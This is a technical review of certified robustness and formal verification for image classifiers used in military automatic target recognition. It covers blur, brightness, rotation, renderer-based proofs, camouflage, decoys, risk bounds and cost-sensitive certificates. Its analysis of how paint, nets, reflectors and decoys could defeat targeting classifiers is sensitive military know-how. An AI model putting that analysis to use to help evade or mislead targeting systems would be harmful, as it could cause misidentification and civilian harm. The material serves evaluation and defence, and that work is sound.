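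The blur property has four parameters. A young fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its energy over 5 × 5 pixels. Two parameters give the fire's position within the central pixel, one gives the amount of blur, and one gives the intensity. The amount of blur varies between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. Elbit keeps the ranges for blur and intensity confidential.

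The sensor manufacturer's blur function is a nonlinear simulation that current verifiers cannot easily process. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained a small network, with 18,521 parameters, to imitate it, and placed this network in front of the detector. They report training and validation errors below the sensor's noise floor, which is good evidence that the imitation is close. But the proofs apply to the patches the network produces, and its error could be larger at untested combinations of inputs. They list verifying the blur network as future work.

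The paper is inconsistent about the number of blur cases. It gives 1,698 backgrounds in its set-up but 2,011 in its results, and the three outcomes add up to the larger number. The reported average time of 2,188 seconds also fits 2,011 cases, but only if each time-out counts as zero seconds. If each time-out counts as the full four-hour limit, the average rises to about 11,100 seconds, or roughly three hours on a graphics processor per background. On average, a successful proof took 8,014 seconds and finding a counterexample took 44.

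Queries with four parameters were therefore much harder than queries with one, though the number of parameters may not be the only reason. The blur queries also pass through an additional network, and the requirement to be proved is different.

The results do not carry over directly to military vehicles. A distant young fire is a bright point that adds to the background, so b + s·t closely approximates its image. A vehicle that fills hundreds of pixels hides the ground behind it rather than adding to it. It also warms unevenly, since the engine compartment heats up long before thick armour does, so a single intensity *s* cannot describe its thermal image.

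### Brightness, contrast and noise in an Airbus classifier

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) compares physical changes with ordinary pixel noise on one network, an Airbus prototype that sorts 32 × 32-pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and images with no object. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

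Their noise specification is the usual L∞ ball. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel. A contrast change moves every pixel towards or away from a fixed grey level μ, here 0.2585:

x′ = μ + c(x − μ)

Both physical changes require only one new input to the network. The next table shows how many correctly classified images the verifier proved robust.

| Change | Permitted range | Proved robust |
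|---|---|---|
| Noise | ±0.05 | 235 of 1,097 (21%) |
| Noise | ±0.1 | 14 of 1,097 (1%) |
| Brightness | ±0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 (98%) |
| Brightness | ±0.5 | 958 of 1,097 (87%) |
| Contrast | *c* from 0.9 to 1.1 | 1,103 of 1,145 (96%) |
| Contrast | *c* from 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 of 1,145 (73%) |
| Contrast | *c* from 0.1 to 1.9 | 241 of 1,145 (21%) |
| Noise and brightness | ±0.05 and ±0.1 | 194 of 1,097 (18%) |
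| Noise and brightness | ±0.05 and ±0.5 | 52 of 1,097 (5%) |

The figures for noise and brightness exclude 48 images whose analysis exceeded 80 hours. Even without those images, the verifier found counterexamples for 325 images and left 537 undecided at a noise level of 0.05.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, and find this reassuring because outdoor light is unpredictable. Part of the difference follows from the specifications. An opponent can choose only one number for a brightness change but 1,024 for noise, one for each pixel. The noise ball of 0.05 already contains every brightness change of up to 0.05.

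A proof for brightness changes of up to 0.4 also covers changes of up to 0.3, and a counterexample within 0.3 is also one within 0.4. The researchers used this reasoning to infer 59% of the combined noise and brightness results, and 62% of the contrast results, without running the verifier, which saved much of the computing time.

Their definitions allow pixel values that no camera records. Adding 0.5 to a white pixel gives 1.5, but a camera would record 1 and lose detail in the bright areas. The proofs therefore cover some impossible images and omit the overexposed ones. A developer could correct this by adding a layer that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which limits each value to between 0 and 1.

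Specifications of this kind suit several of the sensor effects described earlier. When a fire entered the view of the thermal camera with automatic gain, every pixel of the original scene fell to a fifth of its value. A contrast proof with μ = 0 and *c* from 0.2 to 1 would cover this effect with one parameter. On a fixed logarithmic radar scale of 30 dB, a calibration error of 3 dB is a uniform brightness change of 0.1.

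### Shifts, rotations and filters

Rotation is harder to encode because it moves content from one pixel to another. To find the value of a pixel in the rotated image, a program traces it back to its position in the original, which usually falls between pixels, and blends the four nearest values. Each pixel's value is therefore a different curved function of the angle.

DeepG, from Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, encloses each curve between straight lines. For the lower line, it works as follows:

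1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles.
2. Fit a line that stays below all the samples but as close to them as possible.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the curve could dip below the line between samples.
4. Lower the line by that amount.

In their example, a handwritten digit rotates through angles from 0° to 45°, and the line fitted to one pixel's value is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle in radians. The pixel's value could fall below this line by at most 0.10, so the safe lower line is 0.97 − 0.90φ. The verifier receives a lower and an upper line for every pixel, which preserves the link between the pixels and the angle. The next table compares DeepG with plain intervals, which lose that link. The percentages are shares of the images that the network classified correctly before any change.

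| Images | Permitted change | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Rotation up to 30° either way | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Rotation up to 10° either way | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Rotation up to 2° with shear up to 2% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

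The CIFAR-10 network for the 10° rotation classified only 71.2% of unaltered images correctly, so its certified accuracy was a little over 60%.

Training made a large difference. For shifts of up to two pixels, DeepG certified 12.0% of digits with an ordinarily trained network and 46.5% with one trained on shifted images. Adding training against L∞ attacks raised the figure to 77.0%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the gap between the lines acts like pixel noise, which the network has to tolerate for the proof to succeed. Robustness to small pixel changes therefore helps here, whereas it barely helped against radar scatterers.

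Shifts matter to an ATR system because its detector may cut a chip slightly off centre. If the detector cuts only at whole pixels, a shift of up to two pixels in each direction produces just 5 × 5 = 25 chips. Running the classifier on all 25 is a complete check of its robustness to these shifts, and it requires no access to the classifier's internals. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) applies the same idea to rotation, blur and lightening. Pixel positions and colours are whole numbers, so many slightly different angles give exactly the same image after rounding, and only one angle needs to be tested for each distinct image.

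Rotation certificates are less useful for radar because a rotated SAR image differs from the image the radar would record if the vehicle turned. Rotating the image also rotates the radar shadow and the direction in which tall parts lean. When the vehicle itself turns, the shadow still points away from the radar, and different surfaces face the antenna. For a camera that looks straight down, rotating the image is closer to turning the vehicle, apart from the shadow cast by the sun.

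Other methods cover a wider range of changes or improve the bounds. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) offers a toolkit that works with different kinds of network. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bounds made of several line segments. TSS (transformation-specific smoothing, 2021) adapts randomized smoothing to image transformations.

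Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, verify filters and other changes that affect neighbouring values in a coordinated way. A horizontal blur, for example, replaces each pixel with

x′ᵢ = w₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₂xᵢ + w₃xᵢ₊₁

For a fixed image, this is linear in the three weights, so the weights can become the inputs of an extra linear layer, as the intensity did in veriFIRE. The method handles both uniform filters and filters that vary across the image. It verified 78% of 5,508 problems, but these included audio and healthcare networks, so the figure is not a success rate for images.

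### Proofs through a renderer or a generator

A camera moving around a vehicle sees surfaces that are missing from the original image, and filtering or rotating that image cannot supply them. G therefore has to be a renderer, a program that draws the scene from any position. A camera's pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation.

According to *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), camera-motion smoothing produced the first certificates for small changes in all six components of the camera's pose. The method applies randomized smoothing to the pose, but it needs a dense set of measured points from the scene and covers only a narrow range of poses. A later version divides the range into parts to save computation, but still covers only modest movements. Ji and colleagues developed a competing method, so their account is not neutral.

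Their approach bounds the renderer itself. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), introduced it for scenes made of Gaussian splats. These are soft coloured blobs that a program fits to photographs of a real scene, often using hundreds of thousands of them. To draw a pixel, the renderer moves each blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, calculates how opaque it is at that pixel, and blends the colours from front to back.

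The method replaces each of these steps with linear bounds that hold for every camera pose in a range. Blending is difficult to bound because the order of the blobs can change as the camera moves. If several blobs might be in front, a simple bound counts all of them at once, and the pixel can come out white even though it wouldn't in any real view. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing blobs in pairs instead of sorting them.

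The final result is a lowest and highest colour for each pixel. The next table gives the average gap between these two colours, where 1.73 is the distance from black to white. It also gives the gap among randomly sampled views, which is a lower limit on the true gap. Positions are in each scene's own units.

| Scene and camera movement | Parts the range was split into | Time | Gap in the proof | Gap in samples |
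|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer, ±0.1 | 20 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Toy bulldozer, ±0.2 | 40 | 74 min | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Pine trees, ±10 along one axis | 100 | 48 min | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Pine trees, ±10 along one axis | 200 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Garden, ±0.05 along one axis | 1 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The toy bulldozer images are only 80 × 80 pixels, yet the bounds still let the average pixel vary over about half of the full colour range. A classifier would have to give the same answer for every combination of colours within those bounds, including many that no view of the bulldozer could produce. Splitting the range into more parts tightens the bounds but takes longer. For the pine trees, doubling the number of parts narrowed the gap between the bounds by an eighth and took 71% more time.

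Ji and colleagues applied their bounds to an image classifier, an object detector and a pose estimator. They report that the computed bounds exceed the sampled range by at most 3%. This gap is far smaller than most in the table, though the two papers may not measure it the same way. Ji and colleagues also claim guarantees across a full circle around an object. For a camera circling an aeroplane, this means the method finds the parts of the circle where the classifier is provably right, and those parts may not cover the whole circle.

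A learned image generator can replace the renderer. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The reconstructing half is placed in front of a driving controller, so the verifier works with those few numbers instead of the pixels. Kaulen and colleagues describe one group of tasks in the 2025 verification competition in which a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead of the camera. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance.

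A successful proof of this kind shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other. If the generator draws a vehicle at 20 metres as it would look at 30, and the other network makes the same error, the proof succeeds even though the distance is wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generator in the specification. It adds that when a proof fails, an engineer can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof offers no such check, even though a generator that cannot draw difficult scenes makes the property easier to prove.

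Deriving the generator from optics avoids some of this risk. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) builds one from the way a camera forms an image of a known object, and uses it to train networks with a certified limit on their error in estimating the camera's pose. In a test with a real camera and a traffic sign, the errors stayed within the limit. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) certifies estimates of all six pose parameters from an image. Both methods assume that the object's identity is already known, but an ATR classifier has to determine it. A developer could still use such a generator for each class, for instance to prove that the classifier recognises a T-72 from every angle in some range, but this would require an accurate model of the vehicle and the ground around it.

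### Camouflage as a test of the approach

A limited search in 2026 found no published certificate for an ATR classifier in which a model of paint, nets, reflectors or decoys feeds into the classifier. We therefore have to judge by reasoning how well the method might work for these, and paint is the easiest case to work through.

Suppose a visible-light camera's pixel values are proportional to light, and the vehicle has *k* matt panels, each in one shade. Ignoring light that bounces between panels, the image is

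x = b + ρ₁t₁ + ρ₂t₂ + … + ρₖtₖ

Here ρᵢ is the share of light that panel *i* reflects, tᵢ is the contribution the panel would make if it were perfectly white, and *b* is everything else in the scene. This is the veriFIRE layer with *k* inputs instead of one. A proof for all reflectances from 0.05 to 0.6 would cover every combination of panel shades in that range. This specification keeps the outline of the hull and its shadow fixed, unlike a patch specification that lets the opponent draw anything over the vehicle.

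The proof would not cover a pattern that varies within a panel. The evaluator could allow for one by dividing the panels into smaller pieces, each with its own reflectance. But as the pieces approach the size of a pixel, the opponent could again draw a truck on the side of a tank, and no classifier should satisfy a specification that allows this. The evaluator therefore has to decide how fine a pattern an opponent would paint, and the guarantee does not cover anything finer.

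Smaller pieces also make the proof take longer. If the verifier has to divide each reflectance range into ten parts, one panel requires 10 checks, four require 10,000 and eight require 100 million. At one second per check, that is ten seconds, just under three hours and about three years. Verifiers can handle a norm ball, which has one parameter for every pixel, when its radius is small. The proof becomes slow when many parameters have wide ranges, because wide ranges loosen the bounds until the verifier has to split the ranges. Camouflage needs wide ranges because an opponent can choose any shade from nearly black to nearly white.

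Errors in the scene model pass straight into the guarantee. If the real image can differ from the modelled one by up to η in any pixel, the evaluator has to prove

for all p in P and all e with ‖e‖∞ ≤ η: f(G(p) + e) = y

The Airbus results suggest that this allowance could greatly reduce the number of images proved robust. The verifier proved 1,073 of 1,097 images robust to brightness changes of up to 0.1, but only 194 when each pixel could also vary by 0.05, as it might with an imperfect scene model. Training the network to tolerate small pixel changes should raise that number. Without the allowance, the proof would hold for the modelled images, but possibly for no image that the sensor records. Some modelling errors are too large for any practical allowance. For example, if the model assumes that glossy paint is matt, a reflection of the sun can turn a pixel white that the model predicts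 will be dark.

These specifications could work better against some deceptions than others, as the next table shows. The entries are judgements based on the physics, since no study has tested them on an ATR classifier.

| Deception | Possible parameters | What a simple model would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Matt paint in large areas | Reflectance of each area | Gloss, mud and wear |
| Heated or cooled panels | Temperature of each panel | Heat spreading through the metal, weather, automatic gain |
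| Corner reflectors | Position, strength and orientation of each one | Echoes between reflector and hull |
| Jamming by a known device | Strength, timing and modulation of the signal | Signals the opponent has not used before |
| Nets and vegetation | No agreed set | Folds, gaps, movement in the wind |
| Dummy vehicles | No agreed set | Whatever the next manufacturer changes |

Certificates for heated panels and reflectors come closest to being practical. Each has a recognised physical model with few parameters, and both models add the new signal to the original one. The reflector model also needs a parameter for the unknown phase of each echo.

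A net has a tempting simple model, in which the image is a blend of the vehicle *x* and a picture of the net *n*:

x′ = τx + (1 − τ)n

The parameter τ is the share of the vehicle's light that gets through, and the formula is linear in it, so the proof would be no harder than the one for fire intensity. But it would apply only to one picture of one net. When the crew folds the net differently or the wind moves it, *n* changes in hundreds of pixels, and no agreed parameters describe those changes. A real net also lets all the light through its gaps and none through its strands, instead of dimming the vehicle evenly. The evaluator must also set a minimum τ above zero, because at zero the vehicle is invisible.

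For dummy vehicles, both the model and the required answer have to change. The specification would require the classifier to answer "decoy" for every dummy in P, but a manufacturer can build one outside P. A property like the one in veriFIRE could even help the opponent. If a detector's score provably never falls as a tank-like heat pattern gets stronger, a dummy that passes the threshold will still pass it when its heater is far hotter than any engine. A developer who wants the detector to reject such a dummy should therefore require this property only up to the highest intensity a real vehicle can reach.

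## From certified images to the risk of misidentification

A certificate covers changes to one image. Someone deciding whether to use an ATR system needs to know how often it will misidentify objects and how much harm those errors will do. Risk combines the two:

risk = Σ P(c) · e(c) · L(c)

The sum runs over the conditions *c* that the system may encounter. P(c) is the probability of a condition, e(c) is the classifier's error rate under it, and L(c) is the average loss from an error under that condition. The numbers below are invented.

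| Condition | Probability | Error rate | Cost per error | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene with sensor noise | 0.70 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.014 |
| Unusual weather, angle or background | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Deliberate deception | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.180 |

The total risk of misidentification is 0.214. Deception occurs in only a tenth of encounters but accounts for 84% of that risk. A norm-ball certificate mainly applies to the ordinary scenes, which contribute about 7% of the risk.

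### The bound that a certificate supports

Suppose an encounter counts as covered if the recorded image lies within the certified radius of the image the sensor would have recorded without any disturbance. Let *q* be the share of encounters that are not covered. In a covered encounter, the classifier must give the right class if it classifies the undisturbed image correctly and the proof for that image succeeds. Certified accuracy (CA) is the share of images that meet both conditions, so at most 1 − CA of the covered encounters can end in an error. The certificate sets no limit on errors in the other encounters. The overall error rate is therefore at most

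(1 − q)(1 − CA) + q

With q = 0.2 and a certified accuracy of 0.90, the bound is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.28. Raising certified accuracy to 0.99 lowers the bound only to 0.208, and perfect certified accuracy would leave it at 0.2. The next table also includes 0.66, the highest certified accuracy among the six competition networks described earlier.

| Share not covered, q | CA = 0.66 | CA = 0.90 | CA = 0.99 |
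|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are worst-case limits, not estimates, because they count every encounter outside the certified region and every image for which the proof failed as an error. If the classifier were wrong in 3% of covered encounters and 25% of the others, its error rate at q = 0.2 would be 7.4%, far below the bound of 28%.

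The formula also assumes that disturbances are equally likely to affect images with and without a certificate. If an opponent happens to disturb only images that would have had a certificate, the bound becomes q + (1 − CA), which is 0.30 and 0.21 in the two examples.

The opponent largely determines *q*. If every crew mounts a reflector, *q* can rise to 1 for their vehicles, and the bound then allows any error rate. An average over all traffic can hide this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 vehicles are missile launchers and only the launchers carry reflectors. Then *q* is 0.02, and with a certified accuracy of 0.99 the bound is about 3%. But the certificates guarantee nothing about the launchers.

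*q* is also difficult to measure, because doing so requires the undisturbed image of each field encounter. For radar, this image would have to come from the same antenna position, because speckle varies with antenna position.

### From test images to a population

Certified accuracy is an estimate from a sample. If a verifier certifies 90 of 100 independent test chips, the 95% confidence interval for certified accuracy in the population runs from about 82% to 95%. Using 0.82 instead of 0.90 raises the bound at q = 0.2 from 0.28 to 0.34.

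Kerekes (2008) criticised target detection studies for presenting rates from small samples as precise values with no error bars. Ross (2001), in *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics*, found that conventional methods of calculating confidence intervals can misstate the chance of error by up to 50%, equivalent to needing 10% to 15% more samples.

The failure rate can be above zero even when a test finds no failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% confidence upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure give a limit of 1%. In the Boeing study, Venus certified all 20 images it was run on at the smallest radius, which is consistent with failure on up to 14% of similar images.

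Thousands of radar chips may amount to very few trials, because chips of the same vehicle tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction for such clusters is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of chips per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between results for two chips of the same vehicle. The standard MSTAR test has 3,203 chips of fourteen vehicles, or about 229 per vehicle. The table shows the upper limit on the error rate for assumed values of ρ if the classifier made no errors on the test.

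| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,203 | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | 977 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 135 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 28 | 10% |
| 1 | 14 | 19% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size by 96%. The problem is worse for a single class. MSTAR has only three T-72s, and success on all three is consistent with failure on 63% of T-72s. That figure is far too pessimistic because factory-built T-72s closely resemble one another, but this conclusion comes mostly from knowledge about tanks, not from the test.

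Certificates do not enlarge this sample. The norm ball around a chip contains infinitely many images, but all of them are near copies of that chip, showing the same vehicle from the same angle on the same ground. Certifying every chip in the MSTAR test would still provide evidence about only fourteen vehicles.

Some researchers have tried to certify larger regions that new inputs might fall into. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe DeepSafe, which groups data points that share a label and verifies a region around the centre of each group. A system in use could check whether a new input falls in one of these regions. A developer could run the same check on field recordings to measure the share of inputs covered, instead of assuming it. For raw radar chips, speckle would probably keep that share close to zero.

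### Reliability models based on the operational profile

A team at the University of Liverpool and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, among others, has tried to turn local robustness into an overall error rate. The method, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, introduced, relies on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. It divides all possible inputs into small cells and estimates the probability of misclassifying the next input as

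λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose cells so small that each should contain only one true class.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell by fitting a smooth density to operational data.
3. Find each cell's true class, draw random inputs from the cell and count the errors.
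4. Add up the weighted failure rates and calculate a confidence limit for the total.

As a simplified example, suppose three cells cover everything a system meets.

| Cell | Probability | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks in the open | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Tanks in the open | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0050 |
| Tanks partly under trees | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0200 |

The estimated error rate is 2.6%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the rarest cell. An unweighted average of the three failure rates would be 14%.

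Zhao and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary test error on three artificial datasets, whose inputs are points in a square, and on two image datasets.

| Data | Test error | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 3.65% |
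| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53% | 23.4% |

They attribute the low figures for the points to networks that are very robust on such simple data. But if the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the same probability, so a tenfold gap for the sparse data is suspicious. One likely cause is that when a cell contains no labelled data, the method takes the network's majority answer as the true class, so a cell where the network is consistently wrong counts as correct. For photographs, the method probably overestimates the probability of error, because it tests the network on images with random noise in every pixel, which a real camera might never produce.

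In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method to larger images. Because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, they compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile in that compressed form, and tested only a random sample of cells. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle. For the robot, it cut average detection precision on the test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warned that such a large loss can make the system less reliable overall.

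They list seven assumptions. The collected data must represent future use, which they admit may not hold because developers often collect equal numbers of each class. Every cell must have a single true class, and the network must do better than guessing in every cell. Inputs must be spread evenly within a cell. The estimates for different cells must be independent, which they call hard to justify. They also assume that existing data are enough to estimate the smallest distance between classes well, and that sampling cells is the main source of uncertainty. For handwritten digits they used cells with an L∞ radius of 0.3, not far below the change of 0.4 that made people read many digits differently in the study by Tramèr and colleagues.

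A formal proof can replace random sampling within a cell. Dong and colleagues suggest setting the failure rate to the proportion of the cell that the proof covers, but this appears to be a slip, since the safe upper limit is the proportion it does not cover. This limit is useful only if the proof covers nearly the whole cell. For a 128 × 128 chip, a proof whose certified L∞ radius is 99.99% of the cell's radius covers 0.9999^16,384, or about 19%, of the cell's volume. At 99% of the radius, it covers effectively none.

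An adversary makes both the weights and the failure rates unreliable. In the three-cell example, an adversary who moves all the tanks under trees raises the third cell's probability from 0.05 to 0.30. The estimated error rate then rises from 2.6% to 12%, although the classifier has not changed. If the adversary controlled every encounter, the error rate would be 40%.

If an opponent can choose the exact image within a cell, one misclassified image is enough to defeat the classifier, however low the cell's average failure rate is. Against such an opponent, the cell's failure rate is zero if a proof covers the whole cell and may otherwise be 100%. Random sampling cannot establish that the rate is zero, so a proof contributes most in the adversarial case. But the opponent can still move to a cell that the proof does not cover.

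The same difficulty affects the choice of tests. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or very rare in use. This is sensible for accidental failures, but in war an opponent who discovers a rare failure can make it common if they can create the conditions for it. Testers therefore need both a profile of the inputs expected in ordinary use and a separate worst-case analysis of the inputs an opponent could create.

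### Few targets among many vehicles

Even an accurate classifier can produce many false declarations when targets are rare. Suppose a system examines 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are targets. It declares 95% of the targets and falsely declares 1% of the other vehicles. It makes 19 true declarations and about 10 false ones (1% of 980), so roughly one declaration in three is wrong.

| Targets among 1,000 vehicles | True declarations | False declarations | Share of declarations that are wrong |
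|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |

Every row uses the same classifier. Valid certificates for all its declarations would not change the last column, because wrong answers can also be certified. Certified accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each class does not reveal the differences in that column.

An opponent can change these proportions with decoys. If it adds 30 decoys to the 20 targets and the system declares 80% of the decoys to be targets, that adds 24 false declarations and raises the share of wrong declarations to 64%.

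In the original example, the system could make only one false declaration among the 980 other vehicles, a rate of about 0.1%, if 95% of its declarations were to be right. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require testing about 2,900 independent non-target vehicles without an error. The usual ten-class MSTAR set contains only two unarmed vehicles, a ZIL-131 truck and a D7 bulldozer.

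### Proving that one particular error cannot happen

Some errors matter far more than others. Confusing two types of tank may change little, while calling a bus a missile launcher could kill its passengers. A targeted certificate addresses one such error. For an image *x* and a forbidden class *t*, its specification is

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r: f(x′) ≠ t

The classifier's output may change from "bus" to "truck" inside the ball, but never to "launcher". This requirement is easier to prove than full robustness because fewer output changes violate it.

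Randomized smoothing shows how much easier it can be. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the probability of the runner-up class in the usual formula with p_t, the probability of the forbidden class:

R_t = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_t))

Suppose the noise level is σ = 0.25 and the classifier labels noisy copies of a bus "bus" with probability 0.80, "truck" with probability 0.15 and "launcher" with probability 0.01. The ordinary certified radius is computed against the runner-up, "truck", and is 0.23. The targeted radius against "launcher" is 0.40. If "launcher" were the runner-up, the two radii would be equal.

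A developer can also train a classifier to resist the errors that matter. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, put the cost of each possible error in a matrix and penalised the network accordingly. They compared this network with one trained against all errors equally. The table gives the share of images for which the proof could not exclude the stated error, at an L∞ radius of 0.2 for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

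| Error to exclude | Trained against all errors | Trained against this error |
|---|---|---|
| The digit 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Any other digit read as 8 | 5.24% | 0.54% |
| A cat classified as an aeroplane | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| Anything else classified as a ship | 9.42% | 3.06% |

The task in the last row is closest to the ATR problem, where "launcher" would replace "ship". Training for that task also lowered ordinary classification error from 31.8% to 24.8%, presumably because full robustness is harder for a small network to learn. Zhang and Evans describe their networks as toy models and say that a large gap remains between these models and realistic attacks.

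Xin and colleagues applied the idea to larger networks. For one chosen error on CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing certified 50.4% of the relevant images at an L2 radius of 0.5, and their training method certified 92.4%, with slightly better overall accuracy. On photographs of skin lesions, they weighted missing a malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The certified share of the sensitive images, apparently the malignant ones, rose from 11.8% to 34.4%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 82.9% to 83.2%, so it would not have revealed the difference. Even the better classifier recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions.

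A more accurate ATR classifier can do more harm than a less accurate one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 encounters, one classifier makes 50 errors, one of which is to call a civilian vehicle a launcher. Another makes 30 errors, including five of that kind. If that mistake counts as 100 units of harm and any other error as 1, the totals are 149 and 525, so the second classifier does more than three times as much harm.

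A targeted certificate is therefore worth having when one error does far more harm than the others. But a developer could satisfy it by building a classifier that never outputs "launcher", so an evaluator has to report the detection rate for real launchers alongside it. The certificate also doesn't help if the classifier already labels the unaltered image of a farm vehicle carrying pipes as a launcher. Such mistakes on unfamiliar civilian vehicles may be more common than deliberate attempts to make a bus look like a target, since an opponent usually wants launchers to pass as civilian. Opponents do have some reason to provoke a strike on civilians, because it could waste a missile or discredit the attacker.

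The pixel radius is small in either case. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the average simulated reflector changed the image by about seven times the targeted radius in the bus example. A more useful certificate would combine the targeted requirement with a physical specification, proving that no permitted combination of cargo, covers and sun angle makes the classifier label a civilian truck a "launcher". The proof would only need to rule out that label, even if the classifier no longer recognised the covered truck.

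### The case for norm-ball certificates

Some pixel changes that occur without an opponent are small enough to fit entirely inside a certified region. Rounding an image to 256 levels changes no pixel by more than 1/510 of the full range. An L∞ certificate at 1/255 therefore guarantees that rounding will not change the classifier's answer, whatever the pattern of errors. The same reasoning applies to small numerical differences between two image-processing chips, provided the developer can bound them.

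Sensor noise usually moves an image outside the certified ball, but a certified radius may still indicate some resistance to it. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at an L2 distance *R* from an image. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s* in each pixel moves the image across the boundary with probability Φ(−R/s). For R = 0.5 and s = 0.1, this probability is about 3 in 10 million, even though the noise on a 128 × 128 chip has a typical L2 length of 12.8, because only a small part of the noise is in the direction of the boundary. Real boundaries are not flat, so this calculation does not guarantee resistance to noise. A developer can measure that resistance more directly by adding random noise to test images.

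The experimental evidence supports this argument more for fine-grained noise than for weather. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of training smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. They measured the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. The radius fell less under fine-grained changes such as noise than under fog, frost, snow, and changes in brightness and contrast, which reduced it by up to 54%. Networks trained for ordinary robustness remained accurate on the corrupted images, so the images were not simply too difficult to classify.

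Smoothing trains the classifier on independent noise in each pixel, which may explain why the classifier handles broad, smooth changes less well. For an ATR system, such changes would include haze and shifts in camera gain. Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by training on images altered at many spatial scales, which improved certified robustness on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by an average of 18.3% over other training methods.

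*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) cites other work in which adversarially trained networks performed well under random corruptions. Inkawhich and colleagues similarly reported gains under radar phase errors. Both findings concern robust training, though, and a developer could get that benefit without computing any certificates.

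Digital tampering fits the norm-ball model better than any physical deception. An intruder in the data link between sensor and classifier can edit pixels, and a certificate guarantees that no edit within its radius changes the predicted class. But an intruder with that access could also replace the whole image chip, or the label. The small radius is a realistic limit only if something else, such as an operator comparing images, would expose a larger edit. Verifying a digital signature added at the sensor would detect edits of any size made after signing, unless the intruder had the signing key.

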